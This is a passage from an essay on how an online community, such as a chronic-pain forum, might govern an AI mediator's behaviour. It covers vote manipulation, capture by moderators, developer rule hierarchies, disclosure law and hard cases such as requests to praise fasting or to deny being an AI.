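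Truong and colleagues also ran X's published code on simulated ratings, for which they knew how helpful each note really was. In an easy test where the raters weren't polarised and everyone rated every note, only 1.3% of helpful notes went unpublished. With a realistic number of ratings per note, more than 40% went unpublished, even though every rater was honest. A small forum has an advantage because it can ask every voter to rate every proposal.

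In the simulations, dishonest raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted when they made up between 5% and 20% of all raters. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, even without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful ones. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with the final result, but once there were enough dishonest raters, they determined that result themselves. Among the forum's 40 active members, 12% is about five people. The simulations cover only the published algorithm and use invented raters, so they show a weakness but don't measure how often anyone exploits it on X.

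Attackers may also want to push a bad note through. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. This figure comes from simulated attacks on the core formula alone. X adds several safeguards:

- It looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way.
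- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and holds back notes that then score too low.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale.
- It asks a random sample of contributors to rate notes, and blocks a note if their ratings give a very different score from everyone's ratings together.

X introduced the comparison with a random sample because of this research. Anyone can choose to rate a note, but X picks the sample at random. If it asked 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred accounts for every one that ended up in the sample. The forum could also ask 20 random members about any proposal that is about to pass. If open voting shows 60% support and the sample shows 30%, the forum should find out why before changing the mediator.

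Defending against one kind of attack can make another easier. Laprevotte proposes to publish a note as soon as the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. In a replay of X's data, adding this rule to X's system increased the number of published notes by 39%. Random raters judged the extra notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for X's own. The rule cut the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but it raised the share that five accounts working together could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%. The pain forum would have to decide which mistake is worse. Letting a bad change through is probably worse when the rule is about medicines, but letting a few people block a good change may be worse when it is about tone.

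### Defences also protect those in charge

Each of these defences slows change, which helps whoever likes the current norm. Suppose the forum already has a bad norm because its regulars have long answered newcomers with sarcasm. A three-month waiting period excludes the newcomers who were hurt by the sarcasm most recently. If a change needs a majority among regulars as well as among everyone else, five of the ten regulars can block it. Those five, 1.25% of the membership, could keep the mediator sarcastic even if the other 395 members objected.

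Reformers may also look like attackers. They are often few, raise the same subject repeatedly, and may agree on their arguments privately before posting because they expect the regulars to mock them. Software that looks for coordinated voting could flag them along with the supplement company's accounts. A person therefore has to review these flags, and that person should not be among those the reform would affect most.

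The defences can be weaker when a mistake would be easy to undo. A new greeting could pass by a simple majority of voters and expire after a month unless members renew it. A permanent change to how the mediator responds to bad news could require support from both camps. If a proposal has majority support but lacks one camp's support, the forum could try it in a few threads if their authors agree. This gives a minority a way to show that its idea works, which counting votes alone doesn't.

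Bridging also weakens trust because its results are hard to explain. Laprevotte points out that in X's formula, an extra vote in favour of a note can lower its score. Members who lose under such a rule may well suspect that somebody has rigged it. Requiring two separate majorities is cruder, but anyone can check the result by hand.

Moderators can bypass all these defences if they control the instructions. Without any other member's support, a moderator who wants a brisk mediator can delete the line about comfort, keep a proposal off the ballot, or decide who may vote. They can also present the change as maintenance, such as "shortening" the instructions. On Croatian Wikipedia, the people responsible for detecting false accounts belonged to the group that used them, and an interviewee said that one of these people eventually fabricated data.

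The pain forum can reduce this risk by dividing the work. One person can edit the instructions, another can run the votes, and the system can publish every edit with the editor's name. Members also need a written procedure for removing a moderator, which Croatian Wikipedia still lacked in June 2021. On a forum run by two or three tired volunteers, there may be nobody to share the work with, but members could still keep their own copy of the dated baseline where the moderators cannot edit it.

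## How far a community's authority over the mediator reaches

A fair procedure can show what a community wants, but not whether the mediator should do it. Suppose the pain forum avoids capture completely. Members get plenty of notice, a random panel hears the arguments, and large majorities of the regulars and of everyone else vote for a change. The change could still be bad. For example, members might want the mediator to keep a list of local doctors who "don't believe patients" and to warn newcomers about each of them by name. The doctors have no vote, and some of them may have done nothing wrong.

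### The argument for deference

The argument that a mediator should defer to its community has four premises:

1. Appropriate conduct differs between groups, and it changes over time.
2. A group is better placed than an outside developer to say what is appropriate in its own space.
3. The signals that the operator collects represent the group.
4. A mediator acting for a group should follow that group's standard.

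If all four claims are true, the mediator should keep adjusting to whatever standard the signals reveal. Only the fourth is a moral claim. The first three are factual, and they could all be true of a group with a cruel standard. The third is false when ten regulars supply half the reactions, or when members accept things they wouldn't endorse, but a fair vote would largely fix both problems.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) supports the first premise. It models a person as something like a language model, acting by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one. The answer depends on the person's role, the setting and the culture, so norms will differ between groups and can change quickly. Some norms, such as laws, are explicit. People also consistently enforce implicit norms, such as how close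 to stand to someone, without being able to state them.

Implicit norms also support the second premise. Members can't write these norms down for a developer, but they can still recognise a breach, which makes them better judges of examples than any outsider. However, this is a theory of how people behave, and it doesn't establish that anyone ought to follow a particular norm.

In their 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues say they would prefer many AI systems, each customised by the community that uses it. They reject the idea that a society shares a hidden objective that an AI system could discover and serve. In their view, people disagree about fundamental values but can live together because norms and institutions keep their conflicts manageable. An AI system built to one universal standard, they argue, would try to please everyone and end up sounding like a corporate customer service representative.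 With many systems, small groups could try different standards in parallel, and others could copy what worked.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell go further in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that an AI agent that acts often enough on its training alone could displace people's power to set their own norms. No one can write instructions that cover every situation. People fill the gaps by appealing to norms and laws, but these have gaps too, so communities need some recognised way of settling what counts as wrong. An agent that fills the gaps from its training alone would bypass that process.

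If a mediator on the pain forum answers every post about bad news with its developer's idea of sympathy, that idea may become the forum's norm without members ever voting on it. Refusing to defer to the community is therefore not neutral, which is probably the best reason to accept some form of the fourth premise.

### What each proposal would build

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose Model Specification Institutions, bodies that would maintain a standard for AI agents on a community's behalf. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write the standard and approve examples of conduct that meets it. An agent unsure about a case could consult the institution mid-task. Its question would go to a human jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's verdict and is regularly checked against real ones. The members would be chosen by a democratic procedure, much as jurors are,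 rather than by AI developers.

In one of the essay's examples, a retailers' association commits its members' purchasing agents to resisting political pressure when they choose suppliers. Each retailer decides whether to join. Health forums could form a similar association, with a shared standard on medicines and emergencies and a jury of patients and clinicians. Each forum would still control its own tone.

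The essay also distinguishes two properties of an agent. Let $C: S \times A \to \{0,1\}$ record whether a group labels each action in $A$ as permissible in each situation in $S$. An agent is normatively competent if, across the groups it might join, it does almost as well as an agent that knew each group's labels and sanctions from the start. It is normatively compliant if it does few things that the group labels as wrong, even when nobody would punish it for them. A mediator that was rude only in private messages, where no one else could object, might be competent but wouldn't be compliant.

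If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it, even the best learner will break it at first, and on the pain forum this would affect a real person. More importantly, neither definition depends on whether the labels in $C$ are good, so a mediator that complied perfectly with a cruel group's norms would be cruel too.

The essay would also have AI agents help punish violations, for example by refusing to trade with a firm that ignores court orders. A mediator already does a little of this when it reminds someone of a norm. If it went further and ignored members who had broken a norm, those members would find it hard to accept the mediator as neutral in their next dispute.

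Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford University start instead from the ethics of care, which judges conduct by the relationships it sustains. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out their six principles: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. It presents them as an invitation to collaborate rather than a finished framework.

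Tang's talk *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* compares a good AI system to a *kami*, in the Shinto tradition the spirit of one particular river or forest, with no ambition to run the next one. An AI system won't stay within such bounds by nature, so people have to build them in through caps on its resources, time limits on its mandate, agreements not to expand, and a new democratic decision before any change of scope. The pain forum could limit its mediator to 20 replies a day, end its mandate each January unless members renew it, and require a vote before it may send private messages. Problems that one forum can't solve alone would go to a wider body.

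Several commenters on the talk doubted that bounded systems would last. They argued that systems seeking more power tend to acquire it, so a few unbounded ones could displace the rest. Tang concedes that this holds where attack is easier than defence, and would change those conditions through law, shared infrastructure and cooperation. A forum's mediator is far less powerful than the systems the commenters had in mind, but it could face similar pressure from commercial competition. For example, a forum whose mediator writes to lapsed members every day may grow faster than one that limits its mediator to 20 replies.

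None of these proposals has been tested directly. The essay by Hadfield and colleagues is a research agenda, and both papers by Leibo and colleagues are theoretical. Tang has more practical experience. When Taiwan wanted rules against fraudulent deepfake investment adverts, organisers sent 200,000 text messages and brought together 447 demographically representative citizens at 44 virtual tables of about ten. AI systems transcribed the discussions and combined the proposals. The final package won more than 85% support across party lines, and Tang says the amendments passed within months. This is good evidence that a well-chosen group can agree on limits for a contested technology, but much weaker evidence about a mediator, because the citizens were advising a legislature and not supervising an AI system from week to week.

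### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that groups can have norms that harm their own members. Leibo and colleagues agree, and give examples ranging from discrimination to slavery. A group usually knows best what its members expect, but it isn't necessarily the best judge of consequences. For example, the pain forum's members know better than any developer that "stay positive" can hurt, but most of them know less than a pharmacist about what may happen when someone suddenly stops a medicine.

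In the 2026 theory, standards of evidence are also norms, which complicates this. Members may give more weight to one person's story than to a clinical trial, and by their own standards they would be reasoning well. That may explain why an expert fails to persuade them, but it doesn't make withdrawal less dangerous. But outsiders make mistakes too, and many people with chronic pain have met professionals who didn't believe them. The case for overruling a community is therefore good when the harm is serious and hard to undo, but poor when the issue is only its manners.

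Harm to outsiders, such as the doctors on the forum's list, is a problem even if every member benefits. Hadfield and colleagues answer that a community's authority has always been limited. American law lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly, but not beat its children. Similarly, the forum could decide how its mediator talks about doctors in general, while defamation law would protect individual doctors. This reply is sound, but it narrows the fourth premise, since the mediator would follow the group's standard only within the wider society's limits. It also offers little protection where those limits are missing or unjust.

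A fair majority can also treat a minority badly. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree when asked. Suppose the pain forum's mediator looks for people to welcome newcomers and learns who tends to say yes. It would ask women more and more often. Each request would match the forum's practice, though probably nobody would have voted for the result. A group can therefore have authority over how its mediator asks for help without having authority to burden the same people each time.

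One reply is that members who dislike a norm can leave. OpenAI (2025) relies partly on this reasoning in its October 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. But somebody who has spent six years on the pain forum can't easily replace the people who remember her operations. Leaving also makes the norm that drove people out harder to change, as on Croatian Wikipedia.

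Tang points out that people belong to many overlapping communities, so none has complete power over them. Tang also cites a Utah law, in effect from July 2026, that requires platforms to let people take their social connections to another service. This would help a member keep in touch with friends, but it wouldn't move the forum's conversations. And someone whose pain keeps her at home may have few other communities.

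If a model tells someone to halve her tablets, its developer can't reasonably blame a forum's vote. The model wrote the words, and the developer is in a better position to foresee the danger because it has seen many more deployments than the forum's 40 members have. But a developer responsible for everything would also have to control everything, which would bring back the corporate voice. It would be more workable to hold the developer responsible for serious harms it could foresee, and the community for the choices it was able to understand.

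Finally, it is useful for AI systems to behave the same way everywhere. A newcomer can't know that the mediator on this forum, unlike the one on their last forum, never mentions urgent care. Testing also gets harder with every local variation. If reading 100 test replies for one community takes 50 minutes, doing the same for a thousand communities would take over 830 hours. Predictability matters most when someone is frightened or new, so it supports common rules for handling emergencies and for saying whether the mediator is human. It gives little reason to standardise jokes, greetings or reply length.

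### The limits above the community

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal for combining local choice with common limits. It has three tiers: national or international authorities set restrictions, the organisation providing the model adds further rules, and individual users set preferences within both. A community mediator needs a few more tiers.

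| Layer | Who sets it | Example on the pain forum |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures and courts | Newcomers must know that the mediator is an AI system |
| Platform rules | Whoever hosts the community | Nobody may harass members |
| Developer's rules | The company that trains the model | The model may not help with violence |
| Community's instructions | Members, through whoever runs the mediator | Sympathy comes before suggestions |
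| Personal requests | One member | "No suggestions tonight, please" |

The main European law on disclosure is Article 50 of the EU AI Act. It requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extra time for existing systems, but only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. A volunteer who builds a mediator on a commercial model and runs it under the forum's name may well count as the provider.

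Platform rules can be stricter than the law and can change without the community's agreement. Discord, for example, labels bot accounts and prohibits automating ordinary user accounts. The host can also remove the people who run a community, as the Wikimedia Foundation did on Serbian Wikipedia.

Documents from the companies that develop AI models most directly affect the mediator's replies. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions at five levels. Root rules come first, and no one who uses the model can override them. System rules come second. OpenAI sets them, and they can differ between its products. Instructions from developers, meaning the customers who build on OpenAI's models, come third, and instructions from users come fourth. Guidelines come last because context alone can override them. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing.

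OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found the ranking essentially unchanged. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

A community has no level of its own in this ranking. A vote affects the model only if the mediator's operator puts the result into the developer's instructions. If members' posts reach the model as user messages, they all have equal rank, and under the 2025 text a later message overrides an earlier one it contradicts. Suppose a member writes "no suggestions tonight, please", and another replies "oh, give her a few ideas". Read literally, this rule favours the second post. The operator should therefore add an instruction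 that members decide what kind of reply their own posts get.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also added a default of following relevant social norms. This gives a mediator some reason to fit in even without local instructions. Under the new text, a user or developer may explicitly ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that request from what it thinks they want to hear. By the same reasoning, a community's vote has more authority over the mediator than many heart reactions do.

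Some protections are weaker than a forum might expect. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages others who build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it, so the pain forum can't assume that the developer will insist on its line about urgent care. Models also don't always follow the rules. In OpenAI's own measurements of compliance with the Model Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The forum's own test cases should therefore cover the limits it relies on.

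Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure but more explicit protections for users. Operators, the businesses and individuals who deploy Claude, can restrict or adjust its default behaviour, and users can adjust it further within the limits the operator sets. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, refuse to demean users in ways they wouldn't want, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Mowshowitz notes that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's document consists mostly of rules of action. If a forum changes provider, its mediator may therefore respond differently to situations that neither document mentions.

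### Three hard cases

If a support group for people with eating disorders votes that its mediator should congratulate members on long fasts, the mediator should refuse, even if the vote is fair and the members mean it. They know better than outsiders how lonely the illness is and how a lecture feels, but they aren't better judges of what five days without food does to a heart. Someone who is very ill may also not be in a good position to consent, and the harm can be permanent.

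The mediator can still follow the group's other norms. If the group avoids calorie figures, weights and shocked reactions, so should the mediator. When a member announces her fifth day of fasting, it could say that the week sounds exhausting, decline to celebrate the fast, and tell her once where she can get urgent help. Members may respond by switching the mediator off, and then perhaps nobody will mention help at all. That risk is serious and a good reason to keep the refusal narrow. It doesn't justify praise, which would reach every member who posted, at any hour, and would look like the group's considered view.

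The people who write the limit also need to understand the practices it affects. A rule against praising fasting would make the mediator insult a Muslim group during Ramadan. A rule against encouraging people to go without food for days would be better, and people who have recovered from an eating disorder could improve it.

**Mocking newcomers.** A gaming server wants its mediator to greet every newcomer with an insult. There is a case for this. Leibo and colleagues note that friends can turn insults into affectionate banter, and that many cultures and military organisations use ordeals to create strong bonds. Members may also remember their own greeting fondly.

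The members who voted for the mediator to mock newcomers are the people who stayed. Anyone who found the insults hurtful has probably left, and the next newcomer hasn't voted. Banter also depends on a shared history, which a stranger doesn't have. And the mediator would make the custom harsher while seeming to follow it. If members used to mock one newcomer in three and the mediator mocks them all, three times as many are insulted.

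The server therefore has the authority to offer newcomers the insult but not to impose it. The mediator can explain the tradition and ask newcomers whether they want to be insulted. Somebody has to write this step into the instructions, because in OpenAI's ranking, the server's instruction to mock people would outrank a newcomer's request to stop unless a higher rule intervened. Under Anthropic's constitution, the newcomer's wishes matter from the start.

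The members of a bereavement forum want their mediator to use a human name, mention a late husband and deny being an AI. They argue that comfort helps more when it seems to come from a person, and they may be right.

The members who voted for this know the mediator is an AI, so it can't deceive them. For them it is closer to a play they have agreed to take part in. It can deceive only people who missed the vote or join later, and they haven't agreed to anything. A larger majority doesn't help, because the people whose consent matters don't know there is anything to consent to.

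Under Article 50, the mediator's provider would also have to tell newcomers that it is an AI system, whatever the forum had decided. The forum can still have the name and warm manner it wanted, and the mediator needn't repeat the disclosure in every message. But newcomers should see a clear label, and the mediator should answer truthfully when someone asks. The invented late husband has to be removed in any case, because grieving people would be comparing their own loss with one that never happened.

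### Who may move the limits

Limits set from outside the forum also put a few people in charge. A developer's control isn't capture as defined here, because the developer isn't a subset of the forum's members, but the members may not notice much difference. Even a unanimous vote of the members can't change a root rule. Mowshowitz confirms that such rules still come only from the Model Spec, which OpenAI writes.

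In March 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explained that the company doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is reasonable, but any company that writes rules its customers can't override already makes some moral decisions for them. The argument supports having few such rules and giving reasons for each.

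The kind of rule also matters. Outsiders need a much stronger reason to dictate a mediator's manner than to forbid a few harmful acts, because a ban on praising dangerous fasts still leaves the group countless ways to respond, while a prescribed tone leaves only one. OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction, since its October 2026 revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style.

A community shouldn't be able to remove protections for people, and some of these require the mediator to speak. A stricter limit on what the mediator can say therefore isn't always safer. If communities could make the developer's limits stricter but never looser, the pain forum could stop its mediator from discussing medicines at all, even if the developer allowed it. But the forum could also ban any mention of urgent care, which would leave the shaking member worse off.

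The outside limits can also change, sometimes in ways a community would not choose. In the latest revision, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference. The forum's operator should read such revisions and rerun the saved test cases, as after a change of model.

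Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. Anyone may answer, but the company decides how to respond. A 400-member forum would have little influence alone. It could keep a public list of cases where a limit stopped the mediator from doing something members thought was right, and combine it with other health forums' lists. If fifty forums reported that a rule about medicines also blocks ordinary advice on heat pads, a developer would have much better evidence than one forum's complaint.

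A Model Specification Institution would go further, because people the developer hadn't chosen would write the standard. For limits on health advice, its jury could include patients, clinicians, former members and people from outside the forums, and the institution could publish the reasons for each decision. The developer would still have to agree to follow the standard, or be required to by law. Tang suggests that developers could commit in advance to adopting a code of conduct from a citizens' assembly if the process met agreed standards. The institution would also need protection against capture by people with strong opinions about pain medicine, who are more likely than most to volunteer for a seat.
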